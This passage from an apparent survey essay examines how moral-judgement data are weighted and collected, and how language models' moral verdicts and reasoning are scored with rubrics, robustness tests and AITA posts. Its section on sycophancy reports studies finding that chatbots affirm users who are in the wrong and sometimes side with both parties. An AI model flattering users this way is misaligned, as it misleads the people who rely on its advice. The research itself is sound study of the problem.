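Equal shares are only one possible target. Weighting by population gives each person, rather than each culture, the same influence. If group A has 10 million members and group B has 90 million, the weighted result is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30, or 35 per cent. Depending on the weights, the same 1,000 answers can therefore produce an estimate that 75, 55 or 35 per cent of people blame Dana, and the last figure reverses the majority label. A company might instead weight by who uses its product. No statistical method can determine which target is right, so a researcher who publishes a weighted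 corpus should name the population and keep the original answers.

### What weights cannot repair

If group B is missing from the data, weighting cannot add it, because the formula would divide by zero. A filter can cause this by removing all comments written in the style a group tends to use. Even if B is present, its 100 people may all be city-dwellers who read English and do paid surveys, and weighting would then make their views stand for everyone else in B.

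In the example, each judge from B counts nine times as much as a judge from A, so one person in B who types the wrong code distorts the result nine times as much as someone in A who makes the same mistake. The problem gets worse when researchers correct for several traits at once. Twenty countries, two genders, four age groups and three levels of education make 480 combinations, so 1,000 judges would leave an average of about two in each. Statisticians can use a model to borrow information from similar combinations, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about which people are alike.

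Weighting judges also doesn't correct a skewed selection of cases. Researchers can reweight cases too, but only those they have. If a corpus contains no disputes about dowries or about which son should house his parents, no weighting can show what people think about them. Similarly, if the form had no category for a debt between families, the count for that reason stays at zero even if one group's answers are multiplied by five.

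Finally, a representative sample may still consist of careless answers. If most people in both groups skimmed Dana's post, post-stratification will better estimate what the population would say after skimming it. Weighting by culture does not bring the answers any closer to meeting Rawls's conditions, which concern how people judge.

### Asking new people

Collecting new data is the only way to include people missing from existing data, and two recent projects did this for feedback on chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each person answered a survey about their background and values, then talked to chatbots and scored their replies. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, and each is linked to the participant's survey, so researchers can see the background and values of the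 person who gave each score. The project also widened the range of cases, because participants chose what to talk about and were encouraged to have some conversations about values and controversial subjects.

PRISM mainly shows that the choice of participants affects the results. People with different backgrounds raised different topics, and the ranking of the chatbots depended on whose scores the researchers used. The British and American samples were designed to resemble those countries' populations, but the rest of the world was covered much more thinly, and the conversations were in English. Participants also rated chatbot replies rather than judging whether someone's conduct was right or wrong.

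The Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries in more depth. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, first surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. People's preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 language models did. If all the replies on offer express a similar outlook, raters with a different outlook cannot choose a reply that reflects it, so even a representative group of raters would produce skewed preference data.

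The researchers responded by generating deliberately varied replies and collecting almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages. This corrects a skew in what people are given to judge, similar to the skew in cases. But the work covers only five countries, and a model has to write the alternative replies. The model may give a shallow version of an outlook that it has learned mainly from outsiders' descriptions.

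Both projects took far more work than reweighting an existing corpus. A moral corpus would take even more, because someone would have to find local disputes, hear both sides and translate the reasons without losing the concepts behind them. Doing this thoroughly in a few societies would probably be better than gathering a handful of quick answers from every country.

### Models for groups and chosen juries

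A developer could also train a separate model for each group. In the earlier example, one model would learn that 80 per cent of group A blame Dana, and the other that 30 per cent of group B do. This avoids a trade-off that can arise within a single model. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of Cultural Moral Norms in Large Language Models*, found that further training on international survey data improved models' predictions of moral norms across countries but made their predictions of English-language norms less accurate.

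Training a separate model for each culture divides the data, so the model for group B would learn from only 100 judgements. The developer must also decide where one culture ends and another begins. Thirty per cent of group B disagree with the group's majority, so a model that gives them the majority's answer would be wrong about their views.

Kumar and Jurgens tested whether three small models could predict which action a participant would choose, given the participant's moral values, cultural values, self-description or past choices. Moral values helped most, but the predictions were still not significantly better than chance. Larger and more recent models may do better, though people with similar values can reasonably disagree about a case.

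Jury learning also relies on individual predictions, but combines them more openly. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Jury Learning*, where they trained a model to predict how each of many annotators would label a new online comment. The developer then chooses the make-up of the jury, such as six people from group A and six from group B. The system draws juries of that kind from the annotators, predicts their labels and reports the typical result. Practitioners who were asked to choose juries picked diverse ones, which changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

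With six jurors from each group, the expected share who blame Dana is 55 per cent, the same as under equal weighting. The advantage of a jury is that the developer has to choose its members openly, and critics can ask how a different jury would decide. A developer could also include more people with relevant experience, such as those who have looked after a relative's animals. But the jurors are predictions about people. They never hear one another's arguments, and the predictions are likely to be least accurate for groups with few annotators. Gordon and colleagues tested the method on judgements of whether comments were toxic, so their results don't show how well it works for moral dilemmas.

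A system could report the whole distribution, such as 80 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B blaming Dana, instead of producing one answer. This is the most faithful summary and avoids implying that 55 per cent describes either group, but it needs many judges for each case. Estimating a group's share to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 people. UniMoral has three judges per case in each language, so the only possible shares are zero, a third, two thirds and one. With 100 judges for each of its 488 cases in all six languages, it would need 292,800 judgements, about 33 times as many as it has.

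A distribution of judgements also doesn't settle what to do. An adviser can tell Dana that people disagree and explain why, but a driverless car has to choose a course. Distributions therefore suit test sets and advice better than decisions a machine must make immediately. For those decisions, using a chosen jury at least makes it clear whose views decided the outcome.

### An error to filter or a view to represent

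All these methods assume that the data should include differing verdicts. Whether this is right depends partly on the nature of moral disagreement between cultures.

A relativist holds that a moral judgement is right or wrong only relative to a society's standards. If so, group B makes no mistake when it clears Dana, and deleting its verdicts would be like deleting French words from a multilingual dictionary because they are not English. The corpus should instead record which society each verdict belongs to. A relativist should also distrust the figure of 55 per cent, since it reflects neither group's standards.

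Relativism has difficulty with disagreement inside a society. If the local majority settles what is right, anyone who condemns an accepted practice such as slavery is mistaken until enough people agree. Relativism also gives no clear answer when a case involves two sisters and one has married into another culture. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong defends the more moderate view that several moralities can be adequate but some are not, because a morality has to help people with human needs live together. A corpus built on this view would keep many differences between cultures but could still treat some verdicts as mistaken.

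A universalist thinks that at least some moral questions have the same answer everywhere. If two groups judge exactly the same act and disagree on such a question, at least one is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which group to filter out, and neither does the size of each group in a corpus, which depends on how researchers collected the data. Under Rawls's stability condition, if competent judges persistently disagree, neither verdict counts as considered. A universalist therefore needs judgements from other cultures to check those from their own.

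There is some evidence for shared morality. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and dividing resources fairly. The records described these as good in almost every instance. But everyday dilemmas often set such values against each other, and societies that share them can still rank them differently. For example, two societies can both value family and friendship but disagree about which should come first.

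Many differences in verdict are also compatible with universal principles. It may be wrong everywhere to insult one's host, and eating with the left hand may be an insult in India but not in Canada. Delphi's answer about India is then a mistake about a local convention, and the remedy is to record the place. The Norm Bank deliberately mixes moral judgements with social conventions, so it probably contains many such differences.

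The political answer is that people who have to live with an AI system have a claim to influence how it treats them, whether or not their views are correct, just as citizens may vote without first proving that their opinions are true. On this view, representation is a matter of fairness, and the proper weights depend on who is affected by the system. This is the most convincing justification for post-stratification and juries, because neither method makes a verdict more likely to be correct.

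Fair representation can still produce unjust results. A representative sample might favour denying a minority its rights, and counting the minority accurately would not stop it from being outvoted. Most democracies limit what majorities can do for this reason, and a developer could likewise refuse to act on some verdicts, though such limits need their own moral defence. Fair representation is also difficult within cultures, because the people who speak for a group may not share the interests of its women, young people or dissenters.

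The political answer and both sides of the dispute about relativism support much the same policy for building a corpus. Researchers should keep a culture's differing verdicts, record who gave them, and filter out only judgements produced by a faulty process. A developer who uses the corpus to build a system that gives advice or makes decisions faces a harder choice about which views the system should follow. That choice needs a further argument, which a fair sample does not supply.

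### Differences of fact and differences of value

Reasons can help with that further argument by showing what two cultures disagree about. Suppose many people in group B clear Dana because, as one of them writes, "a cousin would have taken the dog". Relatives in their society usually live nearby and help at short notice, but Dana's may not. If Dana's don't, these people have filled a gap in the story with what is normal where they live, and their verdict doesn't show that they care less about promises.

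The researcher can test this by adding a sentence saying that no relative or neighbour could take the dog, then asking new samples from both groups. If the share of B who blame Dana rises from 30 to 65 per cent while A stays at 80, the gap shrinks from 50 points to 15, so about 35 points of the original disagreement depended on what people assumed about the facts. Without the stated reasons, the researcher would not have known which fact to change.

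The remaining 15 points could reflect a difference in values, but the researcher should first look for other factual differences. People in B might think that a cancelled trip matters little because employers there let people move their holidays. If the gap remains after every such correction, and people in B justify their judgements by saying that a younger sister may put her own plans first, a difference in values becomes the best explanation.

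UniMoral contains some of the data needed for such a comparison, because Kumar and Jurgens asked participants to explain their choice and describe its consequence. In one case, a teacher discovers that a student who cares for a disabled relative has plagiarised a thesis. If Hindi speakers expected that reporting the student would end the student's education, and English speakers expected that it would only lead to a rewrite, the two groups could reach different verdicts from the same values. The published analysis uses the descriptions of consequences to test whether models can write similar ones, but does not compare what speakers of different languages expected. With three people per case, researchers would have to pool many cases to find a pattern.

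Ratings on a fixed list are much less useful for this purpose. They can show that Arabic speakers gave sacred values more weight, but not what those speakers believed was sacred or what they expected to happen if someone violated it. Written reasons contain more of this detail, but a translator may replace a local concept with the nearest English one, and people may not mention assumptions that everyone around them shares. Someone from a society where cousins always help might just write "It's only a dog". An interviewer who knows the culture would be more likely to bring out the assumption with a follow-up question.

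Some beliefs are also hard to divide into fact and value. Someone who condemns an act because God forbids it is making claims about both what exists and what deserves obedience. No experiment can settle the first claim, and the person may find it absurd or offensive to be asked to imagine that God permits the act. The stated reason still helps others understand what the disagreement is about, but it gives a researcher no neutral way to correct either side.

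## Testing models against public judgements and reasons

Researchers who test a model against public judgements must choose a scoring rule. The same answers can get nearly full marks under one rule and poor marks under another.

### Five ways to score a model

The simplest score is accuracy against the majority label:

accuracy = (cases where the model's verdict equals the majority label) / (all cases).

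Suppose 100 people judge Dana, and 55 blame her while 45 clear her. The majority label is "wrong". Three models that answer the question many times might do as follows:

| Model | Accuracy against the majority label | Agreement with a randomly chosen judge | Gap from the public's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blames Dana | 100% | 55% | 45 points |
| Always clears Dana | 0% | 45% | 55 points |
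| Blames her 55% of the time | 55% | 50.5% | 0 points |

Majority scoring puts the first two models at opposite ends of the scale, although they agree with almost the same number of people. The majority label is also unreliable when opinion is this evenly split. If 55 per cent of the public would blame Dana and researchers ask five people, the majority of those five will clear her about 41 per cent of the time.

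The last column scores the match with the whole distribution of verdicts. If P(v) is the share of people who give verdict v and Q(v) is the share of the model's answers that do, the gap is

½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. This suits a model meant to predict public opinion. It doesn't suit an adviser, because one that blamed Dana on 55 per cent of the occasions she asked would score perfectly and be no help to her. If an adviser reports how opinion divides instead, researchers can score the percentage it gives.

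Researchers can score how well a model's reasons match people's by measuring the overlap between the principles that the model and a person select, then dividing it by the overlap between two people. For everyday wrongs, Machidon and colleagues' figures give a ratio of 0.83. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's reasons resemble a person's as closely as another person's do, but it would not show that any of those reasons are good.

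A rubric scores quality instead. It is a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid, each with a weight w, and the score is

(Σ w for good points made + Σ |w| for faults avoided) / Σ |w|.

For example, a rubric for advising Dana might give 3 points for recognising that her sister relies on her, 2 for considering what Dana would lose and 1 for suggesting a compromise, with −3 for advising her to invent an illness. A reply that meets only the first two criteria and doesn't recommend lying scores (3 + 2 + 3)/9, or 89 per cent.

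Finally, researchers can measure how stable a model's verdicts are by changing a morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather, and calculating the share of verdicts that flip. They also need to ask the unchanged question twice, since some models change their answers even when the question stays the same. A model that always blames the narrator would appear perfectly stable, so the test should also include changes that ought to alter the verdict.

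### Whether a moral case has a correct answer

Most published tests use some version of the first score. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared verdicts with a reference answer, 33 asked for justifications, 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning and 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. None checked whether a model's justification was the actual basis for its verdict. Only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information, which AITA commenters can say they need by using the code INFO.

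Snoswell and colleagues think relying on reference answers is a mistake. Drawing on Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, they believe that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Researchers have to combine people's judgements to produce one label, but different methods give different labels and nothing shows which method is right. The combined judgements may also contradict one another, as in the discursive dilemma. They conclude that researchers should test for the reasonableness that people expect of one another in a pluralistic society. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

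This is a good argument about Dana's case, but it doesn't apply when nearly everyone agrees. MoralChoice, a set of short scenarios, includes a choice between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring them. If 99 people in 100 say to help, every sensible way of combining their judgements gives the same label, and a model that recommends ignoring the victim should lose marks. Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for "extreme cases", but it has to cover more cases than that phrase suggests. About half of the scenarios in MoralChoice (687 of 1,367) have a clearly preferred action, and many everyday questions are just as easy.

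Disagreement also leaves open whether there is a correct answer. It shows only that nobody can find one by counting votes. Near-unanimity doesn't prove an answer correct either, since a whole society can share a prejudice.

Researchers can score a model on both easy and contested cases by listing the verdicts that a reasonable person could reach in each case and counting how often the model's verdict is on the list. If the list has one entry, this is ordinary accuracy, and if it has two, the model can take either side. Researchers can't decide which verdicts belong on the list by counting supporters, because a view held by 45 people may rest on a misreading and a view held by two may be carefully argued. They could instead use stated reasons, and include a verdict if at least one person has given a reason for it that fits the facts and survives criticism.

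### Rubrics by philosophers and by models

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to score moral reasoning directly. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas the model gives advice, and in others it makes the decision itself. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, 64 per cent of whom held doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each list. The 23,018 criteria are weighted from −3 to +3 and cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, connects them, reasons clearly, and is helpful and harmless.

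These experts are less varied than the public. About 83 per cent came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74 per cent were men. They probably met Rawls's condition of careful thought better than most AITA commenters do, but their idea of good reasoning may come largely from English-speaking academic philosophy.

A rubric should not favour one side of a dilemma. To check for such bias, the team had experts write high-quality essays of about 500 words arguing for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of essays scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Thirty cases are too few to rule out bias in particular rubrics, but the result suggests that the method can be used to assess reasoning without first deciding which conclusion is right.

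Scoring thousands of answers by hand would be slow, so another language model, GPT-oss-120b, checks whether each answer meets each criterion. It agreed reasonably well with human experts, with an F1 of 0.76 on the group of answers where it did worst. Long answers have an advantage because they can cover more points, so the team also reports a length-adjusted score, which is the original score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average answer length in characters. A model that scores 70 with answers averaging 2,000 characters drops to 35, which seems too harsh when the answers need that length.

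Strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the weighted criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these scores understate the models' ability, because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote open-ended answers, and nobody puts every relevant consideration into a single answer. (Lazar also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*.) Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write checklists too. Across 100 cases, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the human lists contained.

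But four much smaller models captured 81.2 to 86.2 per cent, and one with 8 billion parameters did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test that barely separates a small, old model from a leading one may be easy to pass by listing general considerations. The test shows that models can name the considerations that matter in a case, but not that they can weigh them.

Zhu and Lazar also looked for criteria that appeared only in the human lists or only in a model's lists. They compared the human lists with those of 11 models on 100 cases, chosen because the human lists seemed to have the most unique content. The totals below add up all 11 comparisons, so one human criterion can count several times.

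| Subject of the criterion | Only in the human list | Only in the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |

Overall, the models had 5,748 unique criteria and the humans 2,542. About four fifths of the models' surplus comes from the second and third rows, which include advice to present a dilemma in a balanced way or to separate facts from assumptions. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these useful habits may not count as moral considerations. The philosophers more often mentioned general duties and specific effects, such as damage to someone's career.

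Their last argument concerns wording. When a human criterion and a model's criterion made much the same point about an answer, the answer met the human version 81.4 per cent of the time and the model's version 89.4 per cent. Human criteria often combined demands, such as asking for a solution that was both "suitable and humane", although the instructions told the experts to test one thing at a time. The instructions also said that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that many did not and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. After 44 per cent of the criteria were rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

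Some of this rise is probably a fair correction, but some may come from making the test easier. "Recognises that the sister will lose the money for her trip" is harder to meet than "considers the effects on other people", and it better tests whether the model understood Dana's case. The rewriting also reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 11.7 points to 7.6. Models did the rewriting, reviewing and scoring, and both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models scored. A panel of philosophers who did not write the original rubrics should check the new wording before anyone relies on the higher figure.

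Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 per cent is good or bad. The expert essays in *MoReBench* provide a rough comparison. If their scores of 0.53 and 0.55 are on the same scale as the models', the philosophers met fewer of the criteria than most models did. The comparison would be fairer if the philosophers and the models had the same number of words.

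### Changes that should and should not matter

A rubric shows which considerations appear in a model's answer, but not which ones its verdict depends on. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed tests for this difference. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the university where one of them teaches, they distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them based on relevant considerations).

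They propose that researchers write new questions that models cannot have met in training, including some designed so that a model will fail if it relies on predicting what people want to hear. Researchers should also repeat each question in different words and formats, and vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, they could change whether a lie is part of a surprise party, which matters, or whether someone tells it on a Monday or a Tuesday, which does not. Because norms vary between cultures, the team also suggests that developing tests for particular cultures may require a joint international effort.

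A competent model should judge Dana more leniently if her sister has a second dog-sitter ready, which is a relevant change, and keep its verdict if the concert is on Saturday instead of Friday, which is an irrelevant one. The proposal is sound, but it requires someone to decide which details are relevant, and people may disagree about that as much as they do about verdicts.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, carried out a large test of this kind. They used 2,939 AITA posts from January to March 2025, a period they chose to reduce the risk that models had trained on them. Another model edited the posts in 11 ways, and two people who checked 100 of the edits found that all of them preserved the central conflict. Four models, since superseded, then judged the results. The team also varied how they asked for a verdict, using a smaller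 sample.

| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to a separate message | 22.5% |
| No request for a verdict | 55.0% |

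Trivial edits had no more effect than asking again, and both changed verdicts slightly less often than people changed their answers to the divisive kidney cases of Boerstler and colleagues. Changes of viewpoint had a much larger effect, and 27.3 per cent of verdicts flipped when the story was in the third person. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, and 8.9 per cent of them flipped. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped far more often, though the paper gives two rates for them, 30.2 and 54.0 per cent.

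Point of view may be relevant to the verdict. The narrator of a first-person post has an interest in the outcome, so a careful reader may allow for what has been left out. The same story in the third person looks like a neutral report. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can subtly alter how readers see intent and responsibility. But moving identical instructions to another message changed more than a fifth of verdicts, even though it cannot affect what Dana owes her sister.

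The 55 per cent figure is less certain. When models simply received the post and gave advice, another model sorted their replies into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of the replies agreed on the exact verdict only 66 per cent of the time, so some of the changes are probably sorting errors. Models blamed only the narrator in 38.2 per cent of cases when asked for a verdict, and in 9.2 per cent when left to give advice. This result is more reliable, because the two people agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator. Testing models by asking for a verdict may therefore reveal little about the advice that users receive.

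Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested emotional distractions. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as descriptions of a picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before moral questions. For MoralChoice, they measured

p(follows the rule) / (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule)),

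where each p is the probability that the model gives to an action. If the model gives 0.6 to helping the hit-and-run victim and 0.3 to driving on, the result is 0.67.

The study's headline result is that distractors can shift judgements by over 30 per cent, even in clear cases. That figure comes from comparing unpleasant texts with no text in one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. All the texts, including the pleasant ones, made this model less likely to follow the rules, so much of the effect may come from adding several sentences to the prompt. The comparison with neutral texts is more informative, and there the largest drop in clear cases was a little over 10 points.

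The distractors also affected how models judged other people. Unpleasant texts raised the probability that Qwen3-4B would call an action from the Norm Bank wrong by over 15 points compared with neutral texts. On 250 AITA posts, the largest effect was an increase of 4.45 points in "everyone sucks here" verdicts by another small model, Gemma 3 4B. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, mostly showed no significant effect on either set. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, but letting them reason first reduced the effects in clear cases. Shaw and colleagues took the idea from experiments in which smells and noise seemed to influence people's behaviour, though critics dispute some of these experiments. Testing people on the same questions would show whether the models are more distractible than the people whose verdicts serve as the standard.

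### AITA verdicts as a test for flattery

Developers worry that chatbots tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. To detect it, they need cases where the user is in the wrong, and AITA seems to supply them. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose official verdict was YTA. For these and other questions, they measured

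endorsement rate = (replies that affirm the user's action) / (replies that explicitly affirm or reject it).

They concluded that the models overwhelmingly affirmed users' actions, even against human consensus. The affirmation rate excludes noncommittal replies, so a model that affirms 10 users, rejects 10 and hedges with 80 has a rate of 50 per cent.

Later studies have used the same approach. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 YTA posts from ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, to compare chatbots' public interfaces with the versions that programmers use. It scores replies for validation, indirectness and framing.

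The idea of a consensus is the weak point, since most commenters may disagree with the official verdict. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which also uses AITA posts to study flattery, describes them as typically lacking a clear consensus. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) is more careful. It starts with 2,000 posts whose top comment blames the poster, but scores a model's tone only on posts where the model also blames the poster. That left 949 posts for GPT-5.6 Terra, 975 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 869 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 350 for Llama 4 Scout. Together, these sets contain 1,339 different posts. If the study excluded posts for no other reason, none of the four models agreed with the top comment on the remaining 661. All four may have been flattering the posters, or many of the top comments' verdicts on those posts may be doubtful.

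Errors in the forum's verdicts would distort the test in a predictable way. Suppose a fair and well-informed judge would reverse a share e of the YTA verdicts. If a model clears guilty posters at rate f and innocent ones at rate g, its measured flattery is

(1 − e)f + eg.

If 15 per cent of the posters labelled guilty are actually innocent (e = 15 per cent), a perfect judge would clear only those posters and so appear to flatter 15 per cent of the time. A model that blames everybody would score zero and look better. Errors of this size could explain only part of a high endorsement rate, so a high rate would still be evidence of flattery, but small differences between models could reflect differences in accuracy.

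The test could also reward bias against particular groups. If AITA's mostly female commenters are slightly too hard on men, as Hou and colleagues' study of in-group bias might suggest, more of the men in the YTA set will be innocent. An even-handed model would clear them and appear to flatter men. Training a model to score well on the test would then teach it the forum's bias.

Researchers could reduce these problems by using the full count of verdicts and adding posts whose writers the forum cleared, so that a model that always blames the poster no longer scores best. They could also give the model each story from both sides. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that Cheng and colleagues found models affirmed both sides in nearly half of AITA cases. This test doesn't depend on the forum's verdict, but clearing both sides can be right when nobody is at fault. The clearest evidence of flattery would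 be a model that, given the same facts, tells Dana her sister is to blame and tells the sister that Dana is.

### Crowd ratings of moral explanations

Researchers can also ask people to rate a model's reasons, rather than comparing those reasons with people's own. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports two studies that compared chatbots with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist column. In one, students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online found "no significant difference" in value between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's. The research team included Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School. In the other, by Danica Dillion and colleagues, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. That study has since appeared in the journal *Scientific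 Reports*.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people who read an answer quickly may struggle to accept a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought. He considers it wrongheaded to trust the average opinion of casual raters over Appiah's judgement. Rawls would probably have agreed, since such raters have not inquired carefully into the case. The objection is weaker against the first study, because its raters included experts. However, finding no significant difference does not show that two things are equally good.

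The ratings still have some value despite Marcus's objection. They show which advice people find convincing, which matters if the advice is supposed to help them. But a convincing answer may be wrong. Terwiesch himself says it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's moral advice from its delivery, because a persuasive speaker can also persuade people that the advice is good.

Researchers could test how far to trust such raters by planting mistakes in some of the answers. For example, a polished answer to Dana might say that her sister could still book a kennel, which the post rules out, while a plainer answer gets the facts right. If raters prefer the polished answer, their ratings mostly measure style. If they notice the mistake once they have more time and know they will have to explain their rating, the problem is how researchers collect ratings, which is easier to change than the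 raters.
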